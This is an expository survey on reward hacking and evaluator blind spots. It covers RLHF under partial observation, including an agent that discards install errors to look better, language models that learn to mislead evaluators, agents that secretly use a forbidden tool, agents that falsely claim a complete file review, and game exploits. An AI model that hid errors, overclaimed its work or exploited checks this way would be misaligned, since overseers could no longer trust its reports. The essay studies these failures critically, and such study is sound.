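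The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. Examples are the set of all policies and the set of all policies whose return is close to the best. On such a set, a pair of reward functions is exploitable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A simplified reward function therefore can't treat only some unequal policies as equal without also ranking a worse policy above a better one.

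The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a small change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change are the two that the definition requires. If no policy has such a change, the two returns always rise and fall together, so the models rank all policies the same way.

The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that training would find it. The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome, across all states and actions. A reversal larger than ε, meaning that the two policies differ by more than ε under both models, can't occur if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

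H(ε,δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If δ is 1% and the designers accept reversals of up to 1 point of return, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If δ is 0.01%, it is 101 steps, so reducing δ a hundredfold extends the horizon only about ninefold.

The bound is tight, and the paper's example shows that a nearly accurate model can favor a much worse policy. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step while it stays in a good state. One action keeps it there, and the other has a 1% chance at each step of moving it permanently to a state with no reward. The model swaps the two actions, so each of its predictions is off by at most 1%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the better policy earns 100 and the worse one about 50, but the model reverses these figures.

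Because δ measures the worst error anywhere, a single badly modelled action can ruin the guarantee. Omitting something like the rug would put δ close to 1 and shrink the safe horizon to about 1 + ε steps, or 2 steps in the case above.

The paper covers only finite tasks in which the agent sees the full state and leaves partial observation to future work. It also compares returns inside a simulation with returns in reality, as in the *Doom* case, whereas the cleaning robot's reward program misinterpreted real pictures. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to belief-based rewards, though both depend on a model being right about every action the agent might try.

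### When nobody knows which rewards are wrong

A belief-based reward assumes complete knowledge of how observations relate to the world. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) starts from the opposite extreme. It adds a corruption function to a Markov decision process, which converts the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

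They measured failure by regret, the true reward that an agent loses compared with a policy that knew everything from the start. They proved a "no free lunch" theorem that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Where the true reward is 0.8 in one world, it is 0.2 in the other, and the mirror world's corruption function turns that 0.2 into the same observed reward. An agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so if it earns 7 over ten steps in one world, it earns 3 in the other. The robot can suspect that the reward for showering is false, but its observations fit equally well with a world in which its designers want it to shower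 and the reward for baking cakes is false.

Everitt and colleagues find this unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is allowed, the observed reward need not be related to the true reward at all. They also note that someone who knows exactly how the two are related can define a reward without corruption, such as the belief-based reward. Real designers know only part of this relation, so the useful question is how much of it they need to know.

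Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. They found that an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible. If 100 states might be corrupt, its average regret can be 0.99 per step. The agent settles in whichever state looks best on the evidence and cannot check whether that state is corrupt.

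One remedy is to optimise less hard. A quantilising agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If corrupt states are rare and good ones common, it will probably pick a good one. Under the same favourable assumptions, its average regret is at most about 0.06 when no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles, where one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 had a similar observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, although its results varied widely between runs. With only one goal tile, its true reward fell to 0.05. Quantilising therefore works well only when there are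 many legitimate ways to score highly, which is least likely on hard tasks. The general version, for tasks in which an agent can't stay in a good state, also takes too many resources to run in practice.

The other remedy is to give the agent better information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no way to discover that a high reward there is wrong. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it is good for it to stand in the shower.

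If at most q states corrupt the feedback, the agent can learn a state's true reward by asking about it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, the majority answer is correct because at most q of the answers can be wrong. If only one state is corrupt, asking from three states is enough. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average regret falls towards zero.

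Everitt and colleagues think an occasional careful human evaluation could realistically meet this condition, especially if it takes place while the robot is back in the laboratory. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training on a small number of reliable evaluations for a similar reason. They expected an agent trained this way not to hide a mess under the rug, because that would please the user without earning the real reward.

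Majority voting works when errors depend on where the agent is, as with a covered lens or a wet sensor, but fails if every viewpoint has the same error. Everitt and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. If the person who evaluates the office never lifts the rug, the robot will get the same wrong answer in the kitchen, the hallway and the laboratory.

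## What happens when whoever gives the feedback sees less than the agent?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having a person watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one, instead of writing a reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the evaluators to judge depth.

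*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method. The agent starts by acting at random. A program looks for the reward function that best explains a person's choices between clips, and reinforcement learning trains the agent on that function. The person keeps comparing clips during training, mostly ones where the program's estimates are uncertain. About 900 choices, less than an hour of work, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method suits backflips because they are easy to recognise and hard to define. But OpenAI concedes that the results are only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

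### Why a fixed belief goes wrong

If the model is accurate, the belief-based reward resists this trick because it uses the same record the agent has, including the command that moved the claw in front of the lens.

The person comparing clips sees only the video, so they have to guess what the claw was doing, and the right guess depends on the agent's policy.

Suppose that early in training 20 clips out of 100 seem to show a grasp, and that the claw really holds the object in 18 of them. An evaluator who knew these figures would be 90% sure that such a clip showed a real grasp, and might give it a reward of 0.9. This reward is right on average for the early policy, since 20 × 0.9 is 18. But if hovering in front of the camera is easier than gripping, training will shift the agent towards hovering. The 90% estimate would then be badly wrong, and 100 clips of hovering would earn a total reward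 of 90 without a single real grasp.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the opposite extreme, an ideal evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works. This evaluator's feedback would be right on average even if they saw nothing, because they could work out what the policy achieves. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### What the program learns from a partial view

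Lang and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the methods that grew out of the 2017 work and that developers use to train chatbots. They assume that the agent sees the full state of the world, while the evaluator sees only partial observations of it.

RLHF needs a model of how people choose. The standard one assumes that people usually prefer the option with the higher return but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the two are close. If the options have returns G₁ and G₂, the probability that a person picks the first is

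1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β at 1, a lead of 1 point wins 73% of the time and a lead of 3 points about 95%. A program that knows how often people choose each option can work backwards to the difference between the returns. If the evaluators see everything, enough comparisons therefore determine every return up to a constant added to all of them, which makes no difference to which policy is best.

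An evaluator with a partial view sees a sequence of observations, o, that may fit several possible histories of the world. Lang and colleagues write B(s|o) for the evaluator's belief that the true history is s, and assume that the person judges each option by its average return under that belief. The program doesn't know this. It treats the person's judgement as a judgement of the real history, and so learns

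G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′|O(s)) G(s′)

where O(s) is what the evaluator observes when the true history is s. Two histories that look the same to the evaluator get the same learned return, however different they are. Training then selects the policy that looks best on average, and nothing in the process corrects the belief as the policy changes.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The learned return G_obs can be too high or too low. A history's overestimation is the amount by which G_obs exceeds the true return G, and its underestimation is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero if there is no excess. Lang and colleagues average these amounts over the histories that a policy produces and use the averages to define two kinds of failure. In both, they compare the policy with the best policy under the true return.

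A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and the evaluator also overestimates it by more. The definition concerns only the effect on the evaluator's beliefs, so an agent can meet it without intending to deceive.

Overjustification means that the evaluator underestimates a policy's return by less than it underestimates the best policy's, but the policy's true return is lower. In effect, the agent gives up some return to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, so the advisor is better informed but they have no time to plan the next steps.

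Their central theorem applies when the state fully determines what the evaluator sees. If training selects a policy that is best under G_obs but not under G, and the truly best policy is not best under G_obs, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. Let J be a policy's average true return, J_obs its average learned return, and E⁺ and E⁻ its average overestimation and underestimation. For every policy,

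J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

### A software installation in numbers

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log of the results. The agent has to install a graphics card driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. It can install CUDA normally, which logs success or failure, or with a command suffix that discards error messages.

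Installing the driver and stopping has a return of 1. If CUDA also installs, the return is 11. If the installation fails, the return is −4, and if it fails with the error hidden, −5, because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors. (Lang and colleagues let this last penalty vary. Here it is 1 point.)

When a log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the driver, which is worth 1, or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely values the log at their average, −2. A visible failure is worth −4, so an agent that fails raises the evaluator's estimate by 2 points if it hides the error.

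The table gives the average returns in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time and the evaluator is 50% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True return (50% success) | Learned return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | Learned return (90% suspicion) |
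|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success is likely, the normal installation is best, but discarding errors looks best to the evaluator. This is deceptive inflation, and the evaluator overestimates by 1.5 points on average. To prevent it, the evaluator would have to be more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Under the policy that training selects, every silent log does come from a hidden failure, so the evaluator's 50% estimate is the same kind of outdated belief that got the hovering claw rewarded.

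Greater suspicion from the evaluator causes the opposite problem, overjustification, when the next installation is unlikely to succeed. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but the evaluator would take the silent log as a probable cover-up. Attempting the next installation in full view looks better to the evaluator but lowers the true return by 3.5 points.

When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, but RLHF never selects it, whatever the evaluator believes about silent logs. An agent that tries to install CUDA and discards the errors either produces the same log as an agent that stops or ends with a visible success, so it always looks better than the agent that stops.

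In a similar example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The NumPy installer logs only errors, so a log with no error could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. Adding NumPy earns 5 points, a failed attempt loses 1, and half of attempts succeed, so trying is worth 2 points on average. If the evaluator is 90% sure that no error means success, the agent can skip NumPy and still collect 4.5 points of learned return. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent's best choice is to switch on detailed logging, which proves that NumPy is installed but loses a point for cluttering the log.

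### Telling the program what the evaluator can't see

The learning program in these examples learns as if the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues tested what happens if the program is instead given the evaluator's belief and fits the true return to the choices a person with that belief would make. They simulated the evaluator, learned a reward from 28 pairs of histories and calculated the best policy under it. They did this for the two CUDA cases in the table and the two NumPy cases.

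Ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy in all four settings. The version that accounted for the evaluator's blind spots found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the CUDA case with a 50% chance of success, it still discarded errors.

It failed because the evaluator's choices don't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors, so the choices depend only on the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by the evaluator's belief. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, returns of 11 for both fit the choices, but so do returns of 1 for a normal success and 21 for a success with errors discarded. Discarding errors is clearly the best policy under the second pair of returns, and no further comparisons could rule that pair out. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of changes to the return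 that can't be detected from the evaluator's choices.

The other CUDA case has the same ambiguity, but there the program did find the best policy. Lang and colleagues attribute that to luck, so only the two NumPy successes follow from the theory.

In the NumPy example, the evaluator's choices and belief together determine the return. The evaluator can't distinguish stopping after Python from installing NumPy silently, but a program can calculate the return from stopping after Python using logs that are unambiguous to the evaluator. It equals the return from failing visibly after Python, plus the return from stopping at the start, minus the return from failing at the start. Each of these terms can be measured through comparisons. The program can then use the evaluator's rating of the silent log to calculate the return from a silent installation.

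This works because a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, and the same states occur in histories with clear logs. More generally, Lang and colleagues prove that the evaluator's choices determine the return, up to a constant, exactly when any nonzero change to the rewards would change the return the evaluator expects after at least one possible observation. If this holds, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. If it fails, a return that fits every choice can be worse to optimise than the one ordinary RLHF learns.

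In practice, the evaluator's belief is hard to obtain. It covers every possible history, it differs from person to person, and people facing a complex system don't hold such detailed beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what evaluators expect about the few features that matter to the reward. This seems more realistic, but they don't test it in their paper.

### Asking the agent

An agent that has just hidden an error knows that the installation failed, so Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators question the agent about anything relevant to the reward. But an evaluator who couldn't check the work may not be able to check the answers either. Lang and colleagues point out that getting truthful answers is an unsolved problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

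*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn, every sufficiently capable agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers the evaluator would judge correct instead of the true ones. This happens because honest answers lose reward wherever the evaluator is wrong.

Perfect evaluation during training doesn't fully solve the problem. If the evaluator would make mistakes in situations outside the training data, the honest agent and the simulator earn the same reward throughout training and differ only afterwards. Training may then produce either one, unless something besides the reward favours one of them. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that favour honesty on some basis other than the evaluator's judgments, but it doesn't provide one.

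### Experiments with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their evaluators could see all of a model's output but had little time to check it. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten students had ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

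Wen and colleagues trained small, 7-billion-parameter language models on these tasks. For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers or a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbots. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. They compared people's judgements of the models' output before and after training.

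| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong output that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't getting lazy. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though those tests weren't used in training.

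In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and concluded that major bugs might explain a large part of them, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three settings, repeated the experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original study may still illustrate what strong optimisation of a badly flawed reward does to the people judging the output, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

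Human feedback can also be accurate but lack the information an agent needs to improve, even when no deception is involved. In *The Observability Gap* (2026), a coding agent wrote programs that drew scenes, and a person commented only on the finished picture. The person could correctly judge that a scene was wrong, but often could not tell from the picture which part of the code had caused the fault.

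### Graders that read only the final reply

Developers increasingly use language models as evaluators, often giving them only the user's request and the agent's last message. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what such a grader misses on a simulated customer support desk, where an agent checks orders, confirms that a customer is eligible and issues refunds. A script produced 100 correct runs, and Mohammadi created 300 faulty ones, each by inserting a single fault into a correct run.

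Four of the six types of fault, including one in which the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged. A grader based on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the correct runs from which the faulty ones came at the same rate, because the text it read was identical. Its flags therefore did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

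If a developer trained an agent on such a grader's verdicts, the agent would earn the same reward for a refund whether or not it checked eligibility, just as the robot could earn the same reward by cleaning only the visible half of the office.

The same model did far better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. But seeing every step wasn't enough. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, it missed most cases in which the agent looked up an order twice instead of reading the refund policy. The step-by-step grader was also bad at checking the reply. It caught an invented promise of a voucher all 8 times, but caught three other invented promises only once in 42 attempts. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so seeing every step didn't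 enable it to tell good runs from bad ones.

### Training agents on outcomes alone

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on rewards that did not depend on how the agent got its result. In one task, the agent answered questions by searching for information, but it could also use a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers.

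Before training, the models used the forbidden tool in fewer than 1% of cases. Afterwards they used it in 99.7% to 100%. The share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero. In 5% to 15% of cases, the trained agents also presented the result as if it came from an ordinary web search. They could get most of the gain from cheating without misrepresenting the source, because the reward depended only on the answer.

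Li and colleagues supplied the tool deliberately, so the experiment has the same limit as the gardener's bucket. Training also didn't push every kind of deception upwards. In a role-playing task, the agent played a professional who had made a mistake or had a hidden motive, and a user asked about it. Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all tasks, but their own figures for this one differ:

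| Model | Deceptive replies before training | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% |

The reward model's scores rose for all three models. So the two Qwen models raised their scores with less deception, which is possible whenever an honest reply also scores well. An evaluator's partial view makes deception possible, but whether deception is the better strategy depends on what else earns reward.

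### What agents report about long tasks

People who give an agent hours of work usually read only its final message. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked such messages against records of what the agents had done. They gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The files always fitted within the amount of text the model could handle at once, and the prompts asked the agent to report the scope of its review.

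The test was lenient, counting a file as read if the agent had seen one line that occurred in no other file. Agents still failed to read every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In about 53% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in about 27% it did not mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to other agents led them to read more of the files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete still ended in misleading reports.

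Smyth and colleagues didn't examine how the developers had trained these models, so their results can't establish that feedback from evaluators with a partial view caused the behaviour. Such feedback would reward it, though, because someone who reads only the final message can't distinguish a complete review from a false claim of one. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

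## How does a complicated system give an agent ways to score without doing the task?

Even if the designers could observe everything that mattered to their goal, they would still need a system to turn an agent's behaviour into reward. A fault anywhere in that system could let the agent earn reward without doing the task.

Amodei and colleagues compare such faults to software bugs, which become more likely as a program grows more complex. In their example, a *Super Mario* player can in principle execute arbitrary code, meaning that the player's moves make the machine run instructions the game's programmers never wrote. That player could presumably set the score directly instead of playing well.

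Bugs can cause more trouble in training than in ordinary software. A person who hits a bug in a word processor usually avoids it afterwards, because it gets in the way of their work. When an agent in training hits a bug that raises its reward, training makes it more likely to hit that bug again, so even very rare bugs can matter. Suppose random behaviour triggers a glitch in one episode in a million. A tester who watches 10,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but an agent that trains for 380 million episodes, as in one of the experiments below, would meet it about 380 times even if it never learned to seek it out.

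### From behaviour to reward

At least four stages lie between an agent's action and its reward, and a flaw in each gives the agent something different:

- Physics or software: the real world, a simulator or a game determines what the action does. A flaw here lets the agent do something the designers thought impossible, such as pushing an object through a wall.
- Sensors: a camera, a circuit or a program records the result. A flaw here gives the agent a favourable reading without the state that the reading should indicate, as when the cleaning robot covers its lens.
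- Scoring code: a program converts the readings into a number. A flaw here gives the agent points for the wrong event or, in the case of a buffer overflow, for no event at all.
- Training code: another program passes actions to the environment, decides when an episode ends and updates the policy. A flaw here can let the agent end an episode at a convenient moment, or leave the work to some other program.

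A harmless quirk in one stage can become an exploit because of how another stage works. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI trained to play *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item shows up there even though the player hasn't made it and can't use it. This hardly matters to a human player, but the reward code checked whether the item had shown up, so the agent learned to collect rewards for tools it never made. The researchers think this is the main reason it failed to learn even the steps towards a pickaxe, one of the easier tools. They didn't see the problem when they started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games, in which people reliably craft the basic tools.

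A learning algorithm can't separate such quirks from the rules of the game, because its observations and rewards don't show what the programmers intended. In a simulated task, the program sets the transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), including any that result from mistakes. If an error in a chess program let rooks jump over pawns, that move would be available in every game the agent played. The agent that learned to extinguish fireballs in a simulation of *Doom* exploited a prediction error in the same way.

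### An illustrative model of how exploits accumulate

Amodei and colleagues don't say how fast the probability of an exploit grows with complexity. The model below is only an illustration, and its rates are invented.

Suppose a system has n parts, such as physics routines, sensors and scoring rules, and each pair of parts independently has a 0.1% chance of interacting in a way that an agent could exploit. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of at least one exploitable interaction is

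1 − 0.999^(n(n − 1)/2)

The table gives this chance and two variations, one where each pair is ten times safer and one where each part interacts with only four others.

| Parts | Pairs | Chance of an exploit, 0.1% per pair | Chance of an exploit, 0.01% per pair | Chance of an exploit, 0.1% per pair, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 70.6% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
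| 100 | 4,950 | 99.3% | 39.0% | 18.1% |

A system with 100 parts has 110 times as many pairs of parts as a system with 10, so making each pair safer allows only a modest increase in size. If each pair independently has a 0.1% chance of creating an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit reaches 99.3% at 100 parts. Cutting the chance per pair to 0.01% only raises that number to about 315 parts. Keeping parts from interacting helps more in a large system. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes a defence based on this idea, which is to isolate the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can touch. The paper adds that careful engineering can't catch every bug.

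Real flaws come in clusters, which the assumption of independence ignores. For example, one mistake in a physics engine affects every object the engine moves. Suppose the 4,950 pairs fall into 99 groups of 50, and each group is either entirely exploitable or entirely sound. If each pair still has a 0.1% chance of being exploitable, the chance of at least one exploit drops from 99.3% to 9.4%. Any exploits that did occur would be easier to find, because there would be at least fifty of them.

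Testing also breaks the independence assumption. Designers test the common interactions first, so the remaining flaws will mostly be in combinations that nobody considered. The model also includes exploits that an agent might never find, or that might earn it no more than doing the task would. It leaves out exploits that need three or more parts, such as the one found by the hide-and-seek agents described below. I trust only the model's most basic implication, that if parts interact freely, the number of interactions to check grows with the square of the number of parts.

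### Do checks fall behind as agents gain tools?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build a formal argument on the same kind of counting. They adapt a result from economics, in which Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. They start from five axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should be able to deny:

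- The quality of the work has N dimensions, at least two, such as a program's correctness and its readability.
- The evaluation covers only K of these dimensions, and K is less than N.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- If the agent has T tools that it can combine, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact in a meaningful way.

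Under the last axiom, each tool adds one dimension of quality (whether the agent uses it correctly), and each pair of tools that interact adds another (for example, whether the agent correctly passes one tool's output to the other).

In the model, the agent behaves as if it gave a dimension the weight (1 − λ)w if the evaluation doesn't cover it and (1 − λ)w + λr if it does. Here w is how much the designers care about the dimension, r is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent in place of the designers' own aims.

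Suppose the designers care equally about correctness and readability, with w = 1 for both. The evaluation covers only correctness, with r = 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent does best by its own weights when it divides its effort in proportion to their squares. It therefore spends 80% of its effort on correctness and 20% on readability, when the designers would prefer half on each. The result is worth about 5% less to them than an even split would have been.

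Wang and Huang prove that, under the first four axioms, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a dimension the evaluation misses, and the work is always worth less than it could be.

Their other main result is that the coverage K/N falls towards zero as an agent gains tools if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of T, the number of tools. Each new tool costs about as much to connect as the last, but more to test together with every existing tool. With α at 0.2 and one check per tool, an agent with 10 tools has at least 19 dimensions of quality, and its checks cover at most 53% of them. An agent with 100 tools has at least 1,090 dimensions, and its checks cover at most 9%.

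Much of this conclusion is built into the axioms. They assume that the evaluation misses something and that effort follows the evaluation, which nearly implies some neglect of whatever the evaluation misses. Wang and Huang also assume that N grows with the square of T. They concede that N depends on how an analyst divides up quality, but reply that this doesn't matter as long as K stays below N. That is true for the theorem about neglect, but the coverage figures depend on how fast N grows, and so on how the analyst divides up quality. Assuming one check per tool may also be too pessimistic, because a test that runs a finished program exercises many interactions at once.

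Wang and Huang anticipate a version of this objection, that one evaluator could score the whole result. They answer that a single score gives only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But in their model, the designers' objective is also a single number, the weighted sum of all N qualities, and an agent rewarded with that number would divide its effort perfectly. Which qualities affect the score therefore matters more than how many numbers it contains.

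Their theorem doesn't support their further claim that hacking becomes more severe without limit as tools multiply. It shows that some distortion exists whenever the evaluation covers only part of the quality, but not that distortion grows as coverage falls. If the evaluation covered nothing, every weight would be (1 − λ)w, so the proportions would be right and there would be no distortion.

If we extend the square-root example to many equally important dimensions, the way the loss of value changes as tools are added depends on λ. With λ at 0.5, the loss shrinks from 5.0% at 10 tools to 3.3% at 100. With λ at 0.9, it grows from 21% to 43% over the same range, then falls to 23% at 1,000 tools. Low coverage is worst when agents care about little besides the evaluation, but even then the loss eventually declines in this model.

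It is also doubtful that the model describes reward hacking. An agent in it can raise its score only by doing real work on a dimension that the evaluation covers, so nothing in it corresponds to the covered lens or the buffer overflow. An agent that writes correct code with too few comments has neglected a quality, but few people would call that cheating. Neglect amounts to reward hacking when it leaves the task undone, as with the robot that cleans only the half of the office its camera shows. Wang and Huang do discuss agents that weaken the evaluation, but they label those claims conjectures. They also propose giving the same AI model more tools and measuring the qualities that no check covers, but they don't report running this experiment.

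The argument is therefore a good reason to expect agents to neglect what nobody checks, but a weaker reason to expect outright exploits. The observed behavior of agents is better evidence for exploits.

### A boat race and a regenerating shield

In the video game *CoastRunners*, players race boats, and most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on this score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

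The scoring rule allowed this only in combination with the rest of the game. If the targets hadn't reappeared, a second circle would have earned nothing. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon, so a designer could not have found the problem by reading the scoring rule alone. OpenAI suggested remedies such as learning from human demonstrations or adding a little human feedback, but didn't report a fix.

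Something similar happened with *StarCraft II*, a game in which players command armies. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The agents are meant to learn to cooperate and win. To help them, the default reward gives points for damage and kills as well as a bonus for victory.

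Some enemy units have shields, which absorb damage before the unit loses health and recover if nobody attacks for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to spare these units when they could have killed them, let the shields recover, and then damage them again.

Suppose a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Killing it directly earns 150 points for damage. An agent that first breaks the shield and lets it recover four times earns an extra 200, and can still kill the unit later. Dharna and colleagues mention a patch for this exploit but don't describe it. One fix in this example would be to subtract a point of reward for each point of shield that recovers, so that each cycle earns no net reward.

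### The agents that left the fighting to another program

In other early experiments with the same *StarCraft* battles, the reward depended only on the outcome, so it measured what the researchers wanted. Foerster, one of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose during training and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the team looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over their units and fought well enough to win battles.

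The flaw was in the connection between the training software and the game. A more accurate reward would not have prevented this, since the team really did win. The researchers fixed the connection by changing what happened at the boundary, so that the built-in program could no longer take over.

An idle unit in *StarCraft II* normally fights back automatically when an enemy attacks it. In the published environment, Samvelyan and colleagues also replaced the agents' units with copies that don't do this, so that the agents have to discover tactics for themselves.

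### Hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator containing walls, ramps and boxes. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. After a preparation period, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward.

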